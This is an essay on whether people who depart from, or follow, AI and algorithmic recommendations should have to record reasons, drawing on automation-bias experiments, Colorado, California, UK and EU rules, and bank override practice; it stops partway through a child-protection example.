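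The physicians who decided first had the skill to catch the AI's mistakes, since their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. But they changed correct answers to match the AI, and in the last three blocks they would have done better to keep their initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because they remembered the 96%. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had got worse.

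An AI rarely fails completely within an hour, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different sound. Real physicians would also know more about the patient. But the experiment gives reason to worry about override notes, because a physician who records a diagnosis and then changes it to match the AI's never has to write one. The hospital would notice the change only by comparing the physician's first and final diagnoses.

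Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

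### When the AI explains itself too

A person who must justify an override may also have to answer the AI's argument. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how such arguments affect people who know something the AI does not. In the experiment, 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. For the last 20 candidates, they could see ratings for education, experience and "personality fit". The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience.

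The researchers told participants about this gap, had them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and paid them for correct answers. Even so, seeing the AI's reasoning made participants more likely to agree with its recommendation. They agreed 77.3% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, 81.3% with a short piece of reasoning, and 81.7% with a long one. Information about candidates' personality fit improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points for people who saw the long version.

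The effect is small, and the participants were not professional recruiters. But they made less use of what only they knew, and that knowledge is the best basis for an override. Lane and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, similarly found in a study of 228 people evaluating early-stage innovations that an AI's written rationales made evaluators more likely to defer to it.

Neither study required anyone to write a reply to the AI. Such a requirement might have helped, since someone who has to write "personality fit is 5, and the AI did not see it" may give that fact more weight. It could also have discouraged overrides, because disagreeing with three paragraphs of argument takes more work than disagreeing with a number.

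### People also ignore good advice

A rule that encourages deference could be useful where people rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made too little use of an AI's predictions. They paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from an AI that estimated the probability that each statement was true. The probabilities were reliable, so statements given a 95% chance of being true were true about 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better if they had just followed it.

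The main cause was that participants were too confident in their own information, though they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers came from combining the two sources badly.

In their experiment, letting the AI decide when it was confident and giving people the uncertain cases worked best. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases barely helped. Many agencies can't or shouldn't let software decide alone, but they could still require explanations only when someone rejects a confident prediction. A fact-checker's override is most likely to be a mistake when the AI is confident. That may not hold for a caseworker who has just visited the family.

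Specialists can also be slow to accept advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (a narrowed heart valve), none of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's recommendations. Those who accepted more of them generally improved more, but only two improved clearly.

Physicians in the heart-sound experiment made both mistakes. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they would have done better by always following it. In the last block, they would have done better by always doing the opposite of what it recommended. A rule that discouraged overrides would have helped them at first and harmed them later, and most of them would not have noticed the change.

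### When do fewer overrides mean fewer mistakes?

A simple model can separate the two situations. Suppose a person believes that the AI's recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Compared with following the recommendation, a correct departure gains 1 and a wrong departure loses 1. Explaining a departure costs the person *k*, measured on the same scale. The expected gain from departing is then

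*p* − (1 − *p*) − *k* = 2*p* − 1 − *k*

and the person departs only if this is above zero, which means that

*p* > (1 + *k*) / 2

If explaining is no burden, the person departs from the AI's recommendation whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If the burden of explaining, *k*, is 0.4, the person departs only when the probability that the AI is wrong, *p*, is above 0.7.

Now suppose a caseworker handles 1,000 cases and the AI is wrong in 120 of them. Her beliefs could be accurate, or she could be overconfident about the cases where she is only fairly sure:

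| Her *p* | Cases | AI errors if her beliefs are accurate | AI errors if she is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Near zero | 800 | 15 | 30 |

Without a duty to explain, she departs in the first two groups, which makes 100 departures. With a duty that costs her 0.4, she departs only in the first group:

| | Departures | Share of departures that are correct | AI errors she follows | Errors she adds | Final errors |
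|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, no duty | 100 | 75% | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Accurate beliefs, duty | 50 | 90% | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Overconfident, no duty | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Overconfident, duty | 50 | 90% | 75 | 5 | 80 |

If a decision-maker's beliefs are accurate, the duty prevents 20 wrong departures from the AI's recommendations but also 30 right ones, so her remaining departures look better but her decisions get worse overall. If she is overconfident, it prevents 35 wrong departures and only 15 right ones, and final errors fall from 100 to 80. The duty helps only if more than half of the departures it prevents would have been wrong. That is probably true for the bail judges who mostly did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but probably not for the Allegheny County hotline staff who caught faulty scores.

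Once the duty is in force, an agency can't tell from its results which of the two caseworkers it has, because both make 50 departures, get 90% of them right and end with 80 errors. To find out, the agency could drop the duty for a random sample of cases and check whether the extra departures are mostly right.

Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about intelligence analysts who judge which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Two equally skilled analysts will make different mistakes if one wants to avoid false alarms and the other wants to avoid missing a weapons programme. Accountability that only makes analysts more or less willing to raise an alarm changes the mix of mistakes. Accountability improves their judgment only if it changes what information they use or how they use it.

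If the caseworker must put the same effort *k* into an explanation whether she agrees or departs, the requirement no longer biases her towards agreeing, and she departs whenever *p* is above one half. The accurate caseworker goes back to 70 errors, but the overconfident one goes back to 100. At ten minutes each, explaining all 1,000 decisions would take about 167 hours, compared with about eight hours for 50 departures.

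Explaining agreement also has to take as much effort in practice as explaining a departure. If the caseworker can justify agreement by pasting in the AI's own reasoning, the effort of agreeing might be 0.1 while the effort of departing is still 0.4. She would then depart only when *p* is above 0.65, so she would still follow the AI in the 50 cases where *p* is 0.6.

The model leaves out several things, including blame and how much worse some mistakes are than others. Most importantly, it leaves out the possibility that writing a reason changes *p*. A caseworker who starts to explain why a score is too high may notice that her only evidence is a cheerful phone call, and lower her *p* from 0.8 to 0.4. Or she may think of three more arguments for her view and raise it to 0.95 without learning anything new. Suppose trying to write a reason showed the accurate caseworker which of the 50 cases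 at 0.6 the AI had got wrong. She would make the 30 correct departures and none of the 20 wrong ones, and her final errors would fall to 50.

But she may never start writing in those cases. If she expects the burden of explaining to be 0.4, she can follow the recommendation at *p* = 0.6 and move on to the next family.

The duty can also discourage her from looking for mistakes. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and a call to the child's school would settle whether the AI is wrong. Without the duty, the call is worth 0.3 to her, because it has a 30% chance of leading to a correct departure worth 1. With the duty, having to explain the departure takes 0.4 off its value, so the call is worth only 0.18. If the call takes time and effort worth 0.2 to her, she will make it only when there is no duty. Requiring an equally burdensome explanation for agreement would make the call worth 0.3 again, since she would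 have to write something whatever the school told her.

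## Should people also have to justify following the AI?

Under comply or explain, a caseworker who reads a family's whole file and then agrees with the AI's low risk score leaves the same record as one who never opens the file. If the child is later hurt, an inquiry will find the score and the decision to close the case, but no reasons for it. This is the main objection to asking for reasons only when people disagree.

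If people have to justify only their overrides, most of their mistakes may also go unexplained. In the earlier example, the caseworker with accurate beliefs made 80 errors under a duty to explain overrides, and 75 of them came from following the AI, which she did not have to explain.

### False assurance

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which covers 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely", so an agency can comply by adding a person at the end. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that such a person can catch the algorithm's mistakes, and Green found that most research suggests people can't do so reliably. He concludes that these policies do harm,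 because a person in the process makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

A duty to explain overrides could add to the false assurance. An agency could show visitors a folder of careful override notes as proof that its staff think for themselves, even if they cover only 5% of its decisions.

Green's view of human reviewers seems too pessimistic for the hotline staff in Allegheny County, but it is more convincing where people see little besides the score.

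Green wants agencies to justify the algorithm itself before they use it. An agency would have to publish its reasons and evidence that its planned human oversight will work, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved both. The agency would write one long explanation per system instead of thousands of short ones, and the duty would fall on the people who chose the system. This is a good idea, but it can't replace records of individual cases, because no justification written in advance would have included Allegheny County's database fault.

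### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone gives way to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator with little control over a system can similarly end up protecting the system and the company behind it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and they criticised both Uber's approach to safety and the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert while the software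 did almost all the driving.

A caseworker could end up in a similar position. If she follows a score that turns out to be far too low, the agency can say that she had the right to override it and a form for doing so. Even if she checked the file carefully, she has no notes to prove it.

Rejecting the advice may be even riskier. In an experiment published in 2021 by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, participants were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard one.

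Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. More of the mock jurors sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the problem than when the AI had missed it too. These were people reading short descriptions, not real juries, and neither experiment tested whether a good written reason would have protected the doctor.

In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review of research for the French data-protection authority, Barot (2024) notes that the prospect of blame can push decision-makers to accept an algorithm's advice, as it seems to have done with Kentucky's judges.

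Elish's idea is compatible with the experiments. People may blame the person nearest to the machine more than the company that built it, and still blame that person less for following the machine's advice than for rejecting it. A caseworker who cared only about protecting herself would then follow the score. If only overrides required reasons, she would also avoid having to write a justification.

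### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado has written rules that put some of the burden on people who agree with the AI. Its new law on automated decisions covers jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies only if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, so an employer might hope to avoid it by saying that the AI only ranked the candidates and a recruiter decided.

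The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter about recruiting, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about whoever decided, including evidence that this person:

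- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision "not consistent with" the output also counts.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

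Employers who want to rebut the presumption therefore need records of how managers reviewed candidates, including cases where the manager agreed with the AI. They don't need a statement of why the manager agreed. Interview notes and marked work samples might be enough, and a careful manager would have these anyway.

The evidence about time could be especially useful because it is hard to invent. A recruiter who has one eight-hour day to review 300 applications with scores can spend 96 seconds on each. An outsider can see, without reading her reasons, that she probably relied on the scores. The employer is to blame for this, since it decided how much time she had.

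According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption in the August draft applied only if the AI's output was consistent with the final outcome, so an employer triggered it by agreeing with the AI. In the wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough to trigger it, and disagreeing with the AI is now one way to rebut it.

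### What a rejected candidate learns

If the employer can't rebut the presumption and rejects the candidate, it has 30 days to explain what role the AI played. Candidates can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without using AI. Employers can decline some of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

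The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set a standard for these explanations. A company could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but it could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies", the sort of phrase British boards have used for years. The draft also accepted "health condition information" as specific enough, although an applicant would not learn from it which condition mattered or why.

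In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a higher deposit because a system put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord must tell her the score and that it came from her rental history and credit score. In another example, a landlord discloses that an employee reviews the score. Neither tenant learns why a person thought the score was right. The disclosure about the employee is boilerplate even if it is true, because a landlord could put it in every letter.

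In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a student at the University of North Texas, asked Colorado to require records of what human reviewers considered. The landlord's employee might then have to note that she had read the previous landlord's letter, and the tenant could respond to it.

The rules could also have an odd effect on people the AI recommended. Suppose the AI ranks a candidate first and the recruiter rejects her anyway. Her rejection is evidence that the AI did not decide the matter, and if that evidence is good enough, the employer doesn't owe her the explanation. A candidate whom both the AI and the recruiter rejected would get one, even though the candidate ranked first has at least as good a reason to ask what happened.

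### Where Colorado's rules stand

The rules and the law are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Staney reports that, as of early December 2026, the attorney general had adopted the rules but they were not yet final. A court order had also put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge from the AI company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, dates the challenge to April 2026, when it concerned an earlier version of the law.

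Even once enforcement begins, companies may face little immediate risk. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that this promise doesn't bind anyone, and asked for a narrower presumption and at least another year to prepare.

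The law puts its duties on the companies that develop and use AI, not on individual recruiters or loan officers. This should reduce the risk of a moral crumple zone, though an employer could still discipline a recruiter whose records were inadequate.

### California, Britain and the EU

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover fewer decisions because they apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A reviewer could meet these conditions and still agree with the AI every time.

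New British rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. If an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without "meaningful human involvement", it must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards don't apply when staff are meaningfully involved, so organisations have a good reason to say that their staff are involved in this way.

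In a report of 14 September 2026, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not make involvement meaningful. The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that does more than reflect the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. These tests are sensible but hard to apply to someone who has agreed with the AI and written nothing down. The government can reject the committee's recommendations.

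Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 14 does not require them to give reasons for doing so, or for following the output. The Act was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone this to December 2027.

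Article 14 has one stricter rule about agreeing with the AI. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait, generally nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's logs must record who they were. This makes acting on a match harder than ignoring it, which is the opposite of comply or explain. That makes sense when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, while police who ignore a correct match usually have other ways to find the suspect.

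| Law | What counts as real human involvement | Who owes an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | An independent review by someone with time, authority and expertise | The company, after a decision that harms the person |
| California | Understanding the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | The company, if the person asks |
| UK | "Meaningful" involvement | The organisation, if nobody was meaningfully involved |
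| EU AI Act | Trained overseers who can disregard or override the output | The organisation, if the person asks about a decision that harms them |

All four laws require an organisation to give the affected person an explanation in some circumstances, but none generally requires the reviewer to record why they agreed with the AI.

### Reasons on both sides

An agency could go further and adopt a symmetric duty, requiring people to record their reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it. If both explanations take the same effort, disagreeing is no longer more work than agreeing. The record also gives a caseworker something to show an inquiry. A note such as "I agree with the low score. The school nurse saw him on Monday and had no concerns" shows that she considered more than the score.

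Requiring officials to justify following the AI would also give affected people more to challenge. Most people who want to contest a decision are probably contesting one in which the official agreed with the AI, because agreement is so common. Under comply or explain, their files contain no human reasons.

But most agreements are routine, and the person has little to say about them. When drug-safety software required doctors to give a reason for every override, they often chose one they did not mean. Likewise, a caseworker who must justify 900 agreements will soon have a sentence that fits them all, such as "Score is consistent with the file." She could also ask an AI to write longer and more varied explanations, but a supervisor would learn even less from them about what she had checked.

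Requiring people to justify following the AI could also make the important notes harder to find. A supervisor with 100 override notes might see that 30 of them mention the same missing fact. If the agency mixes those notes with 900 explanations of why the score was fine, the supervisor may never notice.

Having to justify following the AI as well as overriding it may not protect the caseworker either. If the score was wrong, her note will show that she endorsed it, and a lawyer can quote it against her. The note helps her only if it includes a fact she checked herself.

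The case for requiring full reasons, whether people follow the AI or override it, is strongest when decisions are rare and serious, such as taking a child from home or jailing a defendant before trial. Officials often have to give reasons for these decisions already, so the agency need only add a rule that the AI's score can't be the whole reason. New Jersey's Supreme Court set a similar rule for most bail recommendations based only on the charge.

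People could also record a brief judgement before they see the output. Under one version of Colorado's August draft, according to the law firm Ogletree, employers could rebut the presumption with evidence of such a record. If a caseworker writes "Close: old bruise, explained by doctor" and then sees a low score, a reader knows her view did not come from the score. Deciding first did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment from a failing AI, but the record would at least show how often people gave up their own view.

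### When disagreement counts as proof

Courts and regulators may reasonably be suspicious when people never override an AI's recommendations. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA counted as an automated decision, even though a bank employee formally decided whether to lend. According to Barot, the court did not regard bank employees' involvement as meaningful because they never contested the score.

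The number of cases matters, though. If an AI is wrong 6% of the time, an employee who has followed it in ten cases has most likely accepted no wrong recommendations, while one who has followed it in 500 has probably accepted about 30.

The danger comes from giving employers credit for overrides. The phrase Staney quotes doesn't make clear whether Colorado's "decision that was not consistent" must be the one in dispute or could be another decision by the same employer. If other decisions count, an employer has a reason to keep a few disagreements on file, and may tell its recruiters so.

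Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 60 are wrong. Recruiters find and override 20 of these, which leaves 40 errors. If the employer then wants 5% of recommendations overridden, and the recruiters meet that target by overriding another 30 at random, they correct about one more error and create about 29 new ones. The employer ends up with about 68 errors, more than the 60 it would have had if the recruiters had followed every recommendation, even though the higher override rate makes them look more independent.

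Sensible recruiters would avoid most of this damage by overriding the AI only where it hardly matters, for example by interviewing the candidate ranked eleventh instead of the one ranked tenth. Their record of overrides would then be harmless but prove nothing. An auditor should therefore treat an override rate near zero as a reason to look at the cases, and give no credit for a higher rate until someone has checked whether the overrides were right.

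### Explaining a sample of agreements

An agency could also ask caseworkers to explain every override but only a random sample of agreements. If the caseworker with 1,000 cases overrides the AI in 100 of them and explains one agreement in twenty, she writes 45 explanations of agreement. At ten minutes each, these take seven and a half hours, compared with 150 hours for explaining all 900 agreements.

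This produces evidence about agreement with reasonable effort, but it hardly reduces the penalty on disagreement. If a full explanation is a burden of 0.4 to her, as in the earlier example, she bears all of it every time she overrides the AI, but an average of only 0.02 when she agrees. She would override the AI only when she thought it was more than 69% likely to be wrong, compared with 70% if agreements needed no explanation.

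The agency would do better to ask for a full explanation in one case in twenty, chosen at random regardless of what she decides. For the other overrides it could ask for a single line, such as "Score counts a man who moved out in April." If she counts the effort of writing that line as 0.05, she will override the AI whenever she thinks it is more than about 52% likely to be wrong. Her 50 full explanations would take a little over eight hours.

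About 45 of the 50 full explanations would be for decisions that agreed with the AI. Some would mention a phone call, a visit or an old report, and others would mention only the score. If most of these 45 mention only the score, the staff probably lack the time or information to form their own view, and the agency can address that before a child is hurt.

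## What would keep the explanations from becoming a formality?

Banks have recorded overrides of statistical models for decades, and they often learn later whether the borrower repaid. So they can compare a loan officer's reasons for an override with what happened. Few courts or child-protection agencies make that comparison.

### What banks have to record

A bank's model scores each borrower, and the bank converts the score into a grade with an estimated chance of default. A credit officer can accept the grade or assign a different one. Many large European banks also use these grades to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. Safer grades reduce that amount, so a bank has a motive to replace its model's grades with safer ones.

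Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation limits the risk that explanations become a formality. As the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes it, a bank must set out when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs and who can approve overrides. It must record each override and the person responsible. Later it must analyse how the loans affected by overrides performed, including the results for each person responsible.

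The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) add that banks should record the size, date and rationale of each override. Banks should limit overrides that make a borrower look safer, but not those that make one look riskier. Spanish police follow a similar one-way rule when they use VioGén.

Recording changes to the inputs is important because staff can alter the figures to get the grade they want. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied almost a quarter of a million loan applications in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). They found that loan officers with volume-based incentives manipulated ratings significantly, even where the model used only hard information, such as income.

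The EBA also expects banks to set a maximum override rate for each model and to improve the model if staff override it often. American bank regulators similarly advised in 2011 that a model often needs revision if staff override it frequently or if their overrides consistently improve the results (as published by the FDIC, 2024). These regulators saw frequent overrides as a possible sign of problems with the model as well as with the staff, whereas a manager may suspect only the caseworker.

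On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the American advice with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides or cover generative AI. Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for not following the new guidance. It still describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes as good practice, so banks may well go on tracking overrides. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

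### How many overrides are too many?

A maximum override rate should depend on how good the model is. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) suggests dividing a bank's grades into "safe" and "risky" and estimating how often the model puts a borrower on the wrong side. If staff override more often than that, either they are changing grades that were right or the model is worse than the bank thought. If they override less often, they may be missing errors, or the model may be better than expected.

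An override rate below the maximum doesn't show that staff are overriding the right cases, so the bank also has to look at repayments. Tasche points out that a single default proves nothing, because even good borrowers have bad luck. Suppose the model puts 50 borrowers in a grade where 6% default, and an officer moves them all to a grade where 2% default. The expected number of defaults is one in the officer's grade and three in the model's. Even if the model's grade is right, there is a 19% chance of one default or none. With 500 such borrowers, the expected numbers would be 10 and 30, and the bank could tell which grade was right. Few officers make 500 similar overrides, so the analysis of each person that EU law requires will often be inconclusive.

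### Do overrides predict who repays?

Loan officers seem to know things that models don't, but they often misuse that knowledge. Nakamura and Roszbach (2013) found that ratings from two large Swedish banks contained valuable private information. But adding a credit bureau's public ratings still improved forecasts of default, which suggests that officers gave their own information too much weight. Tasche cites a study by Brown and colleagues in which widespread discretion may not have made credit assessments more accurate. Most of the banks in that study did not have to meet the international standards for recording overrides.

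Two randomised experiments give different impressions of human judgement in lending, partly because they tested different things. In *Rise of the Machines* (2024), an algorithm that approved car loans earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates. The experiment compared the algorithm with people, so it doesn't show whether people could have improved the algorithm's decisions. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta gave a random half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine's credit score. These lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others on average, according to a later summary in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

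Chen and colleagues looked at what loan officers wrote at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. The company had brought officers back in 2023 because the AI was rejecting too many applicants. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

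The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. Officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They did better when they wrote longer comments or mentioned facts such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, and late on Fridays, when they might have been trying to meet a weekly target.

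This is useful evidence that written reasons can help identify good overrides. But the effects of the comments were small, and officers may simply have more to write about strong borrowers. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers were right to reject anyone.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment on showing loan officers the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that officers who saw these factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but were better at choosing when to disagree. They did so mainly when the factors seemed to contradict one another. In the hiring experiment with Gemini, by contrast, reading the AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept its advice. A few factors may be easier to check against a file than a persuasive paragraph.

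### The applicants who never get a loan

A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can score only some of its overrides:

| | Officer lends | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends lending | Bank sees whether the borrower repays | Override that the bank can't score |
| Model recommends refusing | Override that the bank can score | Bank never finds out |

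The gap encourages caution in lending, as it does with bail. Officers can have defaults to explain only if they approve loans, so a bank that judges them only by their defaults will teach them to refuse applicants.

Some lenders have paid to find out how the applicants they normally reject would repay. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes high-volume lenders that briefly approved every applicant, giving low credit limits to those they would normally have rejected. Lenders can also compare officers who receive similar applicants at random. If one officer lends to 70% and another to 80%, the second officer's additional loans indicate how borderline applicants would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods for the same problem in their study of judges.

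A child-protection agency can see whether anyone reports a family again after it closes a case. If it removes the child instead, it can't see what would have happened at home, and it can't leave children in danger to find out. It can still compare strict and lenient caseworkers if it assigns cases more or less at random.

Reviewers can still check the other overrides for unequal treatment. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which the regulator withdrew in 2026, told examiners to compare applicants from different groups who had similar scores. If officers often overrode low scores to lend to white applicants but not to equally qualified Black applicants, an examiner could find this without knowing who would have repaid.

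### A menu, a text box or both

The EBA tells banks to offer a list of justifications wherever they can. A list makes reasons easy to count, but the EBA's rule is not the result of an experiment. The doctors who chose "will monitor as recommended" and then ordered no test show that a menu choice can mean little. The Chinese loan officers' comments are evidence for free text.

An agency could combine a short menu for the type of reason with one line for the fact behind it. The OCC's old guidance would be a good start for the menu. It divided overrides into those that followed a bank policy, those based on information the model lacked, and those based on "gut feeling". Including gut feeling is sensible because staff who have only a hunch can admit it, and the agency can find out whether hunches are any good. If the menu leaves it out, they will choose another reason and make the data on that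 reason less reliable.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that three kinds of evidence should persuade an organisation to reverse an algorithm's decision: a wrong input, an important fact that the algorithm ignored, or a different answer from an equally good model. An objection to how the model works in general is weaker, because "The model gives too much weight to alcohol" may be true even if the score is right for this family. Their argument concerns people who contest decisions, but the first two kinds of evidence would also suit a menu for caseworkers.

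Neither the lending studies nor the drug-alert study compared a menu with a text box for the same decisions, so using both is a reasonable guess.

### When to write the reason

People who write down their reason before deciding have a chance to notice that the reason is weak. Tetlock's experiment with opinions on public issues supports writing the reason first, but it did not involve a machine's advice.

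A reason written before the outcome is harder to fake. After a child has been hurt, a caseworker knows which facts she should have considered and can claim that she did. The software should therefore timestamp each note and keep the original if she adds to it later. In an emergency, she can act first and write her reason that evening, as long as the record shows the delay.

### Who reads the notes, and how many

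The person who approved an override, whom EU banks have to record, is a poor choice to review it, since criticising the override would mean criticising their own approval. The 2011 American guidance said that people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes, and the same should apply to people who review overrides. Caseworkers should also know who the reviewer is, because an anonymous department is easy to forget. The antibiotic trial suggests that the possibility of a reader can influence people, but it did not test whether naming the reader adds to the effect.

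The reviewer can read a random sample of the notes. Suppose a caseworker writes 100 override notes a year and the reviewer checks ten of them. If 20 of the 100 notes contain a false or empty reason, the reviewer has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only five do, the chance is about 42%. At half an hour per note, the checks take five hours a year for each caseworker. The sample should also include some cases in which the caseworker accepted the AI's recommendation.

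The law professor Adam Samaha has doubts about similar "thoughtfulness audits" for officials. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes him as saying that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that audits cost money, and that the people who could impose them often don't want them. Checking facts partly avoids the first problem, because a reviewer who finds that a phone call never took place doesn't need to judge how hard anyone thought. Samaha's last objection may be the most serious, since an agency that bought software to save time has little reason to pay someone to slow it down.

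How a company evaluates its reviewers afterward also matters. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated loan officers. After that, facts from the interviews helped the officers' decisions more and most conflicts of interest harmed them less, but tiredness and complicated applications harmed them more. The company changed the rule for everyone at once, so other events could have contributed to these changes.

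### How reasons can correct the model

A bank can group its overrides by reason and compare each group with what the model and the officers expected. In this invented example, the model recommends refusing 1,200 borrowers because it expects 8% of them to default. Officers lend to them anyway because they expect only 2% to default:

| Reason for lending | Borrowers | Defaults the model expected | Defaults the officers expected | Actual defaults |
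|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deposits at the bank | 400 | 32 | 8 | 10 |
| Officer knows the owner | 400 | 32 | 8 | 30 |
| Gut feeling | 400 | 32 | 8 | 20 |

The officers were right about deposits, so the bank should consider adding them to the model to reduce the need for overrides. Knowing the owner helped very little, and the bank should stop accepting it as a reason. Officers who cited gut feeling noticed something real but overestimated it, as the Swedish loan officers apparently did. The bank could let them adjust a grade by one step instead of three.

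Tasche recommends studying the reasons for overrides to find factors that the model has missed. In a question to the EBA, a bank suggested doing the same when designing a new model. A public body can learn from departures too, as Virginia did when it rewrote its guidelines for probation violations. Judges followed the new guidelines much more often.

### One override, two explanations

Suppose a nursery reports that a four-year-old girl has twice arrived hungry. The family's risk score is 18 out of 20, which comes with a recommendation to investigate, but the caseworker closes the case. She could write:

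> Score considered alongside all available information. In my professional judgement, current support is sufficient to manage the risk.

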